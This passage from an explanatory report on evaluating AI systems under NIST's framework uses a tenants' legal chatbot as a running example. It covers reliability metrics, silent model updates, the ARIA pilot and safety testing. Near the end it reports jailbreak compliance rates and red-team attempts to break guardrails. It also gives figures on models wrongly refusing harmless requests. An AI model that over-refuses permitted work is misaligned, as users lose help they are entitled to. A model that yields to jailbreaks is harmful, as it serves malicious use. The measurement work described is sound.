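P(i) = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score the model gives to token i, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the only candidates for a deadline are "14" with a score of 2 and "28" with a score of 1, the chatbot writes "14" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and over 99% of the time at 0.2. Evaluators measure the effect of temperature, which can be large, as Wang's results on CRUXEval showed, by repeating each task at the settings users will have.

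A hosted model can answer the same request differently even at a temperature of zero. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change how the hardware rounds its calculations. A repeated request may also run on a different type of chip. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and recorded the log probabilities it gave to possible next tokens. These fluctuated around an average. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny fluctuation can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer depends on that token.

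Agents also depend on search tools, databases and other software, so evaluators break or alter that software on purpose to see how the agents cope. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail with a probability of 20% and, in separate runs, changed names and data formats. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, 13 of the 15 agents kept about 90% or more of their accuracy in each test. The researchers also introduced a fault by accident. Their test software lacked a component, so the agents failed every task that involved an Excel file, which could easily have been mistaken for a weakness of the models.

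Rewording the tasks caused more trouble. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each task in five ways without changing its meaning, much as one customer might write "cancel my subscription" and another "end my plan". The agents kept between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy. Several agents lost far more on open-ended research tasks than in simulated customer service, which has fewer ways to go wrong. This measure compares only averages, so an agent that fails different tasks under each wording can still get a perfect score. The tenants' company should also check how often rewording a question changes the answer.

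### Silent changes to a hosted model

The tenants' company probably rents its model from a provider, and the provider can change it at any time. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers update weights, safety policies and servers without changing the endpoint, the address where customers send requests. It also mentions routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests.

Chauvin and colleagues measured how common such changes are by sending the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and asking for one token in return. They averaged the logarithm of each token's probability over 24 requests and compared it with the average over the next 24. They counted a change only if the difference passed a fixed minimum and was at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average.

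They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a specific change, although Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly.

Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. However, the provider has to return the probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that responded on the gateway OpenRouter did. The check also can't show whether a change affects the advice that tenants get, so the company would repeat its full test whenever the check detected one.

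Even a dated version name may not guarantee a stable result. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) tested agents that adapt to a grader, GPT-4o, and found a strong effect in all eight runs in May 2026 but none in eight repeat runs in June with the same dated version. After checking the procedure and the endpoint, the paper infers that the model was silently updated. This is plausible, but a fault in the experimenters' own software could also produce an effect of exactly zero in all eight runs.

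Undated model names are risky because the provider can point them at a new version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

*RADE* (2026) proposes a measure for comparing versions. The company keeps a fixed set of requests and records whether each version answers, declines, passes the case to a person or takes an action. The drift is the share of requests whose outcome changes. If the new chatbot treats 12 of 200 requests differently, the drift is 6%, and the company reads those 12 to see whether the changes are improvements. It also has to check the answers themselves, because the new version may give a wrong deadline where the old one gave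 the right one, and both outcomes would be recorded as "answered".

Some drift will appear even if nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that in an earlier study, older OpenAI models changed their answers in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases when researchers repeated questions. The company should therefore first compare repeated runs of the old version to learn how much disagreement to expect from chance.

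### Twelve measures of agent reliability

Rabanser and colleagues brought many of these tests together. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve metrics. Consistency is whether repeated runs agree, and robustness is whether performance stays steady despite faults and rewording. Predictability is whether an agent can identify when it is likely to fail. They use safety to mean only how often an agent breaks set rules and how serious the consequences are.

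They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks came from GAIA, which has research questions that require browsing the web and working with files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They used the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set, but only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted every task five times, at a temperature of zero where the model allowed it, and then rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o judged whether the agents had broken rules.

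The tracker gives these ranges, where 1 is the best possible score:

| Dimension | Metric | Range across the 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome in repeated runs | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Same types of action | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Same order of actions | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Similar cost and time | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
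| Robustness | Accuracy kept when data formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept after rewording | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration: confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination: confidence is higher for successes | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score, which combines the two | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a violation | 0.67–0.99 |
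| Safety | Mildness of the violations | 0.39–0.88 |

An agent can be well calibrated but have poor discrimination. For example, an agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which tasks it got wrong. Discrimination is the chance that a success has higher confidence than a failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The agents scored 0.54 to 0.75, so their confidence would be a weak guide to which answers the tenants' company should send to a lawyer.

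Outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. The first version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results. Readers found the mistake, and the corrected scores are higher than those in the preprint.

The corrected formula tends to give scores that are too high when there are only five runs. A task that an agent solves exactly half the time should score 0, but chance imbalances among the five runs raise its average score to 0.2. If the runs are independent, removing this effect would lower the range from 0.55–0.87 to about 0.44–0.84.

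### Reliability compared with accuracy

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. They found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Calibration and safety improved most. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

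The accuracy and reliability trends should be compared with care because their scales differ. Accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. An agent that fails every task in every run gets a perfect score for outcome consistency, so a weak model can start with a high reliability score and have little room to improve. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 on outcome consistency, higher than ten of the others. The result for the newest models on GAIA is better evidence of a gap because it doesn't depend on comparing the two scales.

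The study also covers only two sets of tasks and one software set-up for each. It includes no models released after mid-2026, so newer ones may be more reliable. The low temperature may make the agents look more repeatable than they would be in use.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model accurate enough never to be wrong would also be reliable, but argue that current agents are far from that point. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that an agent acting alone in a high-stakes setting would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the pattern of its errors stopped mattering. They also admit that reliability may be improving fast, even if more slowly than accuracy. A straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in three years, though they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last.

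Consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time is reliable but of little use. For agents that act on other systems or keep a memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability to the four Princeton dimensions.

### What the Princeton researchers asked NIST to change

The researchers sent their comment on the draft benchmark guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on 31 March 2026. They argued that the AI RMF makes "valid and reliable" the basis of trustworthiness, while the draft concentrates on capability. Princeton University's comment asks for six changes:

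- Evaluators should consider reliability alongside capability when they set objectives (Practice 1.1).
- They should check whether a benchmark allows repeated runs and altered conditions (1.2).
- Test protocols should include repeated runs, rewording, faults and questions about the agent's confidence (2.1).
- The analysis should separate the sources of variation and report the worst outcomes as well as the average (3.1).
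- NIST should present the release of transcripts as a precondition for evaluating safety and rule-following (3.2).
- Reports should not treat higher accuracy as proof of higher reliability (3.3).

The request for repeated runs would probably change practice most. In the draft, the number of attempts is mainly a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, so an evaluator with enough questions could run each one only once. That gives a precise average but no information about consistency. Five attempts cost roughly five times as much as one, which is a serious objection for long agent tasks. An evaluator could reduce the cost by repeating only a random sample of the tasks, but the estimate of consistency would be less precise.

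The comment is based on the 14-model preprint, which used the mistaken consistency formula. The argument for repeated runs doesn't depend on that formula, because one run can't show whether a second would give the same result.

### Repeating a test in a second laboratory

A result is reproducible if another laboratory gets the same result from the same test, within the expected error. Suppose the tenants' company scored 80% over ten runs of its 198 questions, and an outside laboratory scores 76% on the same questions. Because the questions are the same, the relevant uncertainty is that of benchmark accuracy. If the variance is split equally between and within questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points and the difference has one of about 0.9. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of four points, so the two tests probably differed in some setting.

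The July 2026 guidance from NAAIMES, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, tells outside evaluators what to record. The main settings are these:

| What to record | Why it matters to a second laboratory |
|---|---|
| Model version and provider | Providers may serve the same model with a shorter context or less precise weights |
| Temperature and other sampling settings | They change how much the answers vary |
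| Reasoning effort | More effort generally raises scores and costs |
| Prompt templates | Rewording can change the score |
| Safeguards on or off | Refusals can lower a capability score |
| Number of attempts and how they are combined | An average, a majority vote and pass@k measure different things |
| Scoring rules and grader | A different grader may give the same answer a different mark |
| Exact version of the test code | A bug fix can change the results |

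The network also advises evaluators to keep complete logs of the model's answers and the grader's judgements, and to label each run as a trial, a development run or the final test. Evaluators should adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another. Otherwise a second laboratory that uses new questions may get a lower score even if it copies every setting. Before the full test, evaluators should compare a few results with published scores, since a large difference may mean the provider is serving a degraded version of the model.

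Testers need to record more details for agent tests, which the guidance does not cover, because the tools, their permissions and the state of any website or database can affect the result.

Once a provider changes or withdraws a hosted model, a second laboratory can use the saved logs to check the scoring and statistics, but it can't generate the answers again. If a model's weights are published, a laboratory can keep a copy and rerun the test, although different hardware may still produce slightly different answers.

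### Documenting the limits of the tested conditions

To help organisations document the limits of their results under MEASURE 2.5, the NIST Playbook suggests that they define the operating conditions and social setting for which they are validating the system, and record how they set the system's limits. It also suggests that they document the system's variance and their measures of robustness and reliability.

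The tenants' company could state that in March it tested one dated model version from one provider, with the temperature and instructions its users will have. It could say that it asked 198 questions in English about one state's housing law, ten times each and in five wordings. It would report the average accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly all ten times, and how much accuracy fell after rewording. It would also list what it did not test, such as messages in Spanish, photographs of letters, long conversations and periods when the search tool is down.

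Such a statement can go out of date without the company noticing. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model named in compliance documents may not be the one customers get. The company should therefore record when it last checked the endpoint, and repeat its tests when the provider announces a change or its own checks detect one.

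## Combining benchmark tests, red teaming and trials with users

The tenants' company can fill some gaps in its testing by writing more questions, for example in Spanish. But its staff can't easily predict what a worried tenant will type, or whether the tenant will understand the reply and act on it. To find out, the company has to watch people use the chatbot. It also has to test what happens when someone deliberately tries to make the chatbot fail. It then has to interpret the test scores, records of attacks and completed questionnaires together.

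NIST tried one way of combining these methods in a pilot evaluation called ARIA 0.1. Five organisations submitted seven applications for testing, all of them chatbots based on language models, according to the report on the pilot, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (NIST AI 700-2; Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025).

### The purpose of the pilot

A benchmark can show that a model produces a harmful statement, but not whether anyone would come across the statement in normal use, believe it or act on it. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes having people use applications in realistic scenarios and recording which risks occur.

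The ARIA pilot was meant to develop methods, so its results don't certify any product. An interview published by AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, describes ARIA as a research programme that is not for oversight, reporting or certification. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) also barred participants from advertising that they had taken part.

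### Harmless tasks that stand for real risks

NIST can't ask volunteers to extract instructions for a biological weapon, so it used harmless tasks with a similar structure:

| Scenario | What the application should do | Risk the scenario stands for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without revealing what happens after a given episode | Easier access to dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Suggest meals that fit the user's diet, allergies and tastes | Worse performance for some groups of people |
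| Pathfinder | Plan a trip using correct facts about places, times and costs | Confabulation |

Each scenario has guardrails that specify what the application must withhold and what it must provide. A TV chatbot that refuses every question would violate them by withholding permitted content, even though it never reveals a plot twist.

NIST has long used such stand-ins. Since 1996 it has tested speaker recognition on recorded telephone conversations instead of setting up tests inside banks and call centres. Spoilers are a less direct stand-in for information about weapons, however. Developers train models to refuse questions about weapons, but few train them to protect plot twists, so an application might leak spoilers and still handle dangerous information well, or the reverse. Schwartz and colleagues planned to check in each round of ARIA how well the scenarios represent the underlying risks.

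### Fixed prompts, attacks and ordinary use

Every application went through three kinds of test. In the first, which NIST calls model testing, software sends a fixed script of 16 prompts, all listed in the report's appendices (NIST, 2025). Three are about the series *Friends*, including a request for the plot with no spoilers beyond the 22nd episode of season 4. Eight are requests for hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July under different conditions, such as a nut allergy, coeliac disease, a $50 budget or a preference for raw food. The other five are about a weekend trip from Gaithersburg, Maryland, to Baltimore, including one that asks how the plan changes if a friend uses a wheelchair. A script this short can only confirm that an application basically works and that its guardrails hold when nobody is attacking them.

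Red teamers tried to break the guardrails in either direction. For Pathfinder, NIST suggested getting the application to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Afterwards, the red teamers reported how many attacks they tried, how many worked and how much effort it took.

The field testers received a general goal, such as planning a trip, and chose the details themselves. They first talked to an application about any topic they liked, then worked on their task until they felt they had the information they needed. They rated the answers for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and said how likely they were to watch a series, cook a meal or take a trip they had discussed.

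This is closer to ordinary use than a scripted test is, but the testers still worked on an assigned task. Someone about to pay for a flight might check the application's claims more carefully than a tester would, and a tenant facing eviction might be too frightened to check them at all.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes how NIST combined the results. It reports answers from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, and expert annotations of 196 sessions. The whole pilot produced 508 annotated dialogues, so these smaller numbers may cover only the three applications whose scores NIST published.

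### From dialogues to judgements

Seven annotators read the dialogues and answered set questions about them, without being told which kind of test a dialogue came from. They could often guess, since an attack is easy to recognise. They made 1,582 annotations in five categories:

| Category | What annotators assessed | Annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Whether the application violated a guardrail | 964 |
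| Dialogue utility | Whether the answers were useful and up to date | 391 |
| Interaction style | Whether the answers seemed, for example, confident or persuasive | 100 |
| Content characterisation | Whether the answers were relevant and informative | 65 |
| Dialogue dynamics | How the user and the application responded to each other | 62 |

The design sent only dialogues with a violation on to all five categories, which partly explains the small numbers at the bottom. But every dialogue was supposed to get a utility assessment, and 391 annotations are too few for 508 dialogues.

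The pilot report gives the judgements about guardrails before and after a step called calibration:

| Did the application violate a guardrail? | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | None listed |
| Not reached, because of the answer to an earlier question | 223 | None listed |
| Total | 964 | 267 |

In the calibration process described in the design document, several annotators judge each dialogue separately, then meet regularly to discuss difficult cases. They try to resolve their disagreements by consensus in a formal review. If they can't, NIST keeps the different answers instead of taking a majority vote, because the disagreement may reveal something about the context.

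Among the definite answers, the share of violations fell from 29% to 18%. The review didn't necessarily overturn 136 of the 185 violations, because some of the original judgements were about the same dialogue and a consensus would merge them into one. The 267 calibrated judgements also can't cover all 508 dialogues, so the two columns may describe different sets of conversations. Neither percentage is a failure rate for any one application, since both combine several applications and include deliberate attacks.

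Still, the gap matters to anyone who sets a limit on violations. If the tenants' company allowed violations in at most 25% of red-team conversations, a similar drop during calibration would turn a failure into a pass. The company should therefore decide before testing which judgements count.

### Combining the answers in a measurement tree

NIST combined the annotations and questionnaires in the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx). Contextual robustness means an application keeps working well in various real settings and meets its users' expectations. The pilot version gives a risk score from 0 to 10 for validity and reliability, and higher scores mean more risk.

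The index is a measurement tree. Its leaves are the individual answers, and each node above them summarises the nodes directly below it, for example by their average, median or maximum. The top node is the final score, which readers can trace back down the branches. An ordinary accuracy score is a tree with only two levels, the graded answers and their average.

The Pathfinder application shows how this works. Its field testers rated helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 7. The published scores fit a simple conversion in which the best rating becomes 0 and the worst becomes 10. A median rating of 6 is one step from the best on a scale with six steps, so its risk score is 10 × 1/6 = 1.67. NIST then calculated the final score as follows:

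1. The field testers' answers gave scores of 1.67 for unhelpfulness, 3.33 for inaccuracy, 1.67 for incompleteness, 1.67 for dissatisfaction and 3.33 for non-factual information. The median of the five is 1.67.
2. The annotators' assessments of the field-test dialogues gave seven scores, from 0.72 for not working as claimed to 7.41 for low-value information. Their average is 3.06.
3. The field-testing score is the average of 1.67 and 3.06, which is 2.36 before rounding of the inputs.
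4. In the same way, the red teamers' answers (2.24) and the annotators' assessments of the attacks (3.52) average 2.88.
5. The fixed prompts had no human user, so their score of 0.72 comes from the annotators alone.
6. The final score is the highest of 0.72, 2.88 and 2.36, which is 2.88.

Greenberg and colleagues confirm that the tree uses the maximum at the top and averages below it, and that it uses medians only in field testing. The published figures fit a median of the field testers' answers and an average of the annotators' assessments. Averaging the field testers' five scores would have given 2.33 instead of 1.67.

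### How the summary method changes the result

If NIST had averaged the three kinds of test at the top, every final score would have been lower:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Final score (maximum) | If averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 | 1.99 |
| TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 3.38 |
| Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 | 4.16 |

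The highest score came from a different kind of test each time. Without the field testers, the TV application's final score would have been 3.55 instead of 4.29, and without the fixed prompts, the meal planner's would have been 3.39 instead of 6.30. These results are the pilot's best evidence for combining the three kinds of test, although some of the differences may be due to chance because there were so few tests.

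Schwartz and colleagues wanted to prevent strengths in one area from hiding weaknesses in another. Taking the maximum across the three kinds of test does this, but a single unreliable result can then determine the final score. The meal planner's 6.30 comes from the fixed prompts, and Greenberg and colleagues point out that the high scores behind it are based on small samples.

Lower in the tree, averages can still hide a serious weakness. In Pathfinder's red teaming, guardrail violations are one of eight annotator scores and count as much as unnatural dialogue. If the violation score had been 10, the worst possible, instead of 3.87, the final score would have risen only from 2.88 to 3.26. NIST plans to explore giving the items different weights. It is up to the organisation to decide in its release rules whether good results should be able to offset bad ones at all.

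The way a tree groups its data also affects the result. Greenberg and colleagues give an example with four data points, 1, 3, 2 and 2. If the first two form one group and the last two another, the average of the group averages is 2. If the 1 forms one group and the other three points form another, the average is 1.67, because the 1 counts as much as the other three together.

Evaluators can also compare trees node by node, which is stricter than comparing only their top scores. Greenberg and colleagues prove that trees with the same structure and summary methods have a partial order, in which one tree ranks at or below another only if its score at every node is at or below the other's. Suppose a new version of the tenants' chatbot resists attacks better than the old one but confuses more tenants. Its top score may be lower, but neither version ranks below the other in this order, so the company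 has to decide which change matters more.

### Limits of the published scores

The table does not show that Pathfinder is safer than the meal planner. NIST warns that comparing the applications is not meaningful, because they perform different tasks. The scores also lack uncertainty estimates. Greenberg and colleagues consider the trees better suited, for now, to describing one application than to ranking several.

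NIST decided after testing which questions would count towards validity and reliability. This makes construct validity harder to defend, since nobody had designed the questions as a set to measure that construct. For future rounds, NIST plans to match questions to constructs while writing the questions.

Some of the scores also look suspiciously uniform. For low-value information, all three applications scored 4.69 in red teaming, and they scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing. Chatbots that plan trips, discuss television and suggest recipes are unlikely to produce the same amount of padding. The scores may reflect the annotators' habits or the way NIST processed a small number of annotations. Either way, this item is little help in evaluating any particular application.

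### What users notice and what they miss

The results for TV Spoilers show why users' opinions can't replace expert judgement. The field testers' risk score for revealed spoilers was 0, meaning their median answer was "strongly disagree" to the statement that the application had given them spoilers. But annotators who read the field-test dialogues scored guardrail violations at 3.26.

Both may be right. A median can be 0 even if a large minority of testers saw a spoiler. Annotators also counted permitted information that the application withheld, which the questionnaire statement did not mention. But people who haven't seen a series may fail to recognise a spoiler. The pilot plan treats the difference between actual and perceived exposure as a separate result, which it calls the exposure-perception gap.

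The experts also missed some of the users' annoyance, which doesn't always show in a transcript. Field testers put the TV application's dissatisfaction score at 5.00, the middle of the scale, while the expert annotators put it at 3.06 for the same kind of test.

Annotators scored the meal planner 6.30 on the fixed prompts, but field testers scored it only 2.03. Greenberg and colleagues offer three explanations. The field testers may have overlooked faults that the annotators noticed, the application may handle isolated automated prompts badly, or the fixed prompts may not resemble the way people plan meals. The first explanation would cast doubt on the field testers' score, and the third on the fixed prompts. The company could distinguish between them by having experts annotate the field testers' conversations for the same faults.

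A field trial of the tenants' chatbot would probably miss similar problems. Tenants can tell the company whether an answer was clear and what they intend to do next, but they can't be expected to notice that it gives the wrong deadline. Housing lawyers would therefore have to read the same conversations.

Trials can also uncover problems that nobody thought to test for. In GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's Mark Przybocki gives this as a reason for including people, who may reveal effects "that are not known ahead of time". For instance, a tenant might forward the chatbot's reply to the landlord as if it were a lawyer's letter, which no question in the company's benchmark would have revealed.

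To learn whether tenants are better off with the chatbot, the company would also need a comparison group that looks for advice without it. The difference between the two groups is called uplift, and researchers use the same design to measure how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a NIST draft about such evaluations, SP 2400-801, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

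### What a trial costs

People are expensive to recruit and slow to test, so trials tend to be small. Suppose 19 tenants try the chatbot, the same number as the field testers Greenberg and colleagues report, and four of them misunderstand their rights afterwards. The observed rate is 21%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 9% to 43%. The company would need around 255 tenants to estimate such a rate to within five percentage points. Schwartz and colleagues expected that later rounds of ARIA might involve several thousand people.

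People also have to read and annotate the conversations. Schwartz and colleagues describe this work as entirely manual and labour-intensive at first, with some automation to follow once they had validated the method. They add that writing good scenarios is slow and requires experts from several fields. Greenberg and colleagues likewise warn of a substantial initial investment in specialised staff and infrastructure.

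The pilot also took a long time. NIST published the first version of its plan in May 2024 and the report in November 2025. If a company rents its model, the provider could replace it before a trial that long ended. A private trial of one product can be much faster, but it will still take longer than rerunning a benchmark.

It therefore makes sense to run the cheap tests first. NIST assumed that the submitted applications had already gone through extensive model testing and were nearly ready for deployment. The tenants' company could use its 198 questions to reject weak versions, ask red teamers to attack the best one, and invite tenants only after fixing the faults the red teamers find. This order also protects tenants from errors that a benchmark could have caught.

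In September 2026 Jensen, Przybocki and colleagues published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of an ARIA-style evaluation.

### Rules on human subjects

MEASURE 2.2 calls for evaluations that involve people to meet applicable requirements, including those that protect human subjects, and to represent the relevant population.

The main US regulation is the Common Rule, which generally requires informed consent and review by an ethics board for research on people that federal agencies conduct or fund. NIST's own trials needed approval from its Research Protections Office before anyone could enrol. A private company testing its own product with its own money usually falls outside the Common Rule, although privacy and consumer law still apply. The "applicable requirements" may therefore be much lighter for the tenants' company than for NIST.

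The Generative AI Profile adds suggestions that apply regardless of who pays. One of them, MS-2.2-003, is to let participants withdraw or revoke their consent to the use of their data. To do this, the tenants' company needs to be able to find and delete one person's conversations. It should also tell participants that the chatbot may be wrong, and have a lawyer correct any dangerous advice before they act on it, because a tenant who follows such advice could lose their flat.

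Protecting participants can make results harder to check. Greenberg and colleagues released the code for their trees with example data instead of the real answers, citing human subjects protections. Outsiders can therefore verify how the calculation works but can't repeat it on the pilot's data.

The requirement for representative participants is hard to meet in a small trial. If the company recruits through its website, it will mostly get people who are comfortable with chatbots and write good English. Tenants who are elderly, have little English or share a phone may misread the answers more often. The company could recruit some of them through advice centres and report their results separately, but testing only a few people in each group would reveal only the most common problems.

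### Building an evaluation from an organisation's goals

ARIA tested every application in the same three ways. In August 2026 NIST released a draft of a more general method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2). NIST says organisations can use it to build their own assessments for many types of AI, from statistical models to agents. The name combines TEVV with the idea of an athletic contest with several events.

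Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names its four stages. The tenants' company might go through them like this:

| Stage | What the company might do |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organise | State that it wants to know whether tenants get correct advice and act on it in time |
| Define and construct | Define correct advice and understanding, then choose tests for each |
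| Apply and measure | Run the tests and collect the data |
| Synthesise and interrogate | Combine the results, look for conflicts and gaps, and decide what they support |

The result is a TEVV-Athlon, in which Events and Tools test the system and produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the company, the Events might be a benchmark run, a red-teaming session and a trial with tenants, and the Tools might include a questionnaire and a model grader. One Block might concern the accuracy of deadlines and another the tenants' understanding. Several Events can provide data on the same Block, so if the chatbot gives correct deadlines on the benchmark but wrong ones in the trial, the company will see the conflict when it combines the results.

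The draft includes an example of a complete TEVV-Athlon and practical advice on running one. NIST asked for comments by 6 October 2026 on topics including the draft's definitions, the framework's flexibility and any kinds of testing it doesn't cover well.

Marks, who advises companies on risk and compliance, welcomes the lack of a standard list of tests. In his experience, organisations become good at proving they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. He also highlights the draft's warning about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being good once it becomes a target. NIST's remedy is to use several complementary methods, including tests in real conditions.

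Flexibility has a drawback that Marks mentions only indirectly. An organisation that designs its own assessment can leave out the Event its system would fail, and a buyer will have trouble comparing two vendors that chose different Events. Marks suggests asking what an evaluation was meant to find out, why the organisation chose those measurements, which assumptions affected the results and what it didn't test. The answers would help a buyer notice a missing trial with tenants, but only if the vendor is honest. An independent assessor, as in MEASURE 1.3, could check them.

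## Safety: harmful output, safe failure and dangerous capability

Even if the tenants' chatbot always gave correct legal advice, a landlord could ask it for a fake court order to frighten a family out of their flat, and a more capable chatbot would write a more convincing one. Accuracy tests wouldn't reveal this risk, or show what the chatbot does when its search tool breaks down or when a tenant asks about a subject on which it has little information. MEASURE 2.6 covers these cases.

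### The three demands of MEASURE 2.6

NIST combines three demands in this outcome:

- The residual risk must not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance.
- The system must be able to fail safely. If a component breaks, the company should be able to limit the damage.
- The system must behave properly beyond the limits of its knowledge. NIST mentions this as a particular case of safe failure, but it needs its own tests because nothing has visibly broken.

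Residual risk depends on the whole product, so the company has to test the model together with its instructions and filters. It can't just multiply the failure rates of the parts. If the model complies with 6% of harmful requests and a filter stops 90% of harmful answers, the product lets through 0.6%, but only if the two fail independently. A request with a disguised purpose may get past the model and also produce an answer that looks harmless enough to pass the filter, and then the real rate could be much closer to 6%.

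The Generative AI Profile suggests seven actions under MEASURE 2.6:

| Action | What NIST suggests |
|---|---|
| MS-2.6-001 | Assess harm to the people who see sexual, offensive or violent material while they train or maintain the model |
| MS-2.6-002 | Assess the training data for bias, private information, extremism, weapons information and similar content |
| MS-2.6-003 | Re-evaluate the safety features of a fine-tuned model when its risk exceeds the tolerance |
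| MS-2.6-004 | Review the output for validity and safety, including any generated code |
| MS-2.6-005 | Verify that the system can monitor its output, and can handle and repair errors after a security problem |
| MS-2.6-006 | Verify that the system properly handles requests that could lead to malicious or illegal use |
| MS-2.6-007 | Regularly evaluate whether people can circumvent the safety measures |

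The tenants' company rents its model, so it can't inspect the training data and would have to ask the provider about MS-2.6-002. MS-2.6-003 is oddly worded, because a company usually learns that a risk exceeds its tolerance by testing for it. NIST's related action, MS-2.7-008, is more useful here. It calls for verifying that fine-tuning (further training on a company's own examples) has not compromised the safety controls, which means testing after every round of fine-tuning.

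### Harmful and harmless requests

To carry out MS-2.6-006, evaluators usually give the system a set of harmful requests and count how many it complies with. They also need a set of harmless requests, because a chatbot that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. The two error rates are

- wrongful compliance = harmful requests answered / harmful requests asked
- wrongful refusal = harmless requests refused / harmless requests asked

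Harmless requests are most informative as tests when they resemble harmful ones. For example, a model should refuse a landlord who asks how to forge a tenant's signature but help a tenant who asks how to prove that a signature is forged. A model that reacts only to the word "forge" will treat both requests the same way.

Suppose the company tests its chatbot with 200 harmful and 300 harmless requests. The old version complies with 12 harmful requests (6%) and refuses 9 harmless ones (3%). The new version complies with 2 harmful requests (1%) but refuses 54 harmless ones (18%). A report that gave only the rate of compliance with harmful requests would make the update look like a clear improvement.

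How much the second rate matters depends on how common harmful requests are. If one request in a thousand is harmful, then 100,000 requests include 100 harmful ones. The new version complies with about five fewer of those, but refuses about 15,000 more harmless requests. The company might accept that trade-off if a harmful answer could get someone killed, but probably not if the worst outcome is a rude letter.

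Searching for phrases such as "I can't help with that" is an unreliable way to score refusals. A program that does this counts an answer as a refusal even if the chatbot apologises and then gives the instructions anyway, and it counts a vague, useless answer as compliance. Evaluators therefore have a person or a model grader judge how much real help the answer contains, and they have to correct for the grader's errors as they would for any open-ended answer.

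Evaluators can run the same harmful requests again with a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's safeguards. In September 2025 CAISI reported that the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. These results can go out of date, because developers train their models against known jailbreaks and attackers invent new ones.

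Many real requests fit neither set because they are dual-use, meaning that the same information has good and bad uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 such questions about chemistry that Scale AI developed with NIST's testing centre. About 30 leading models answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dual-use. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

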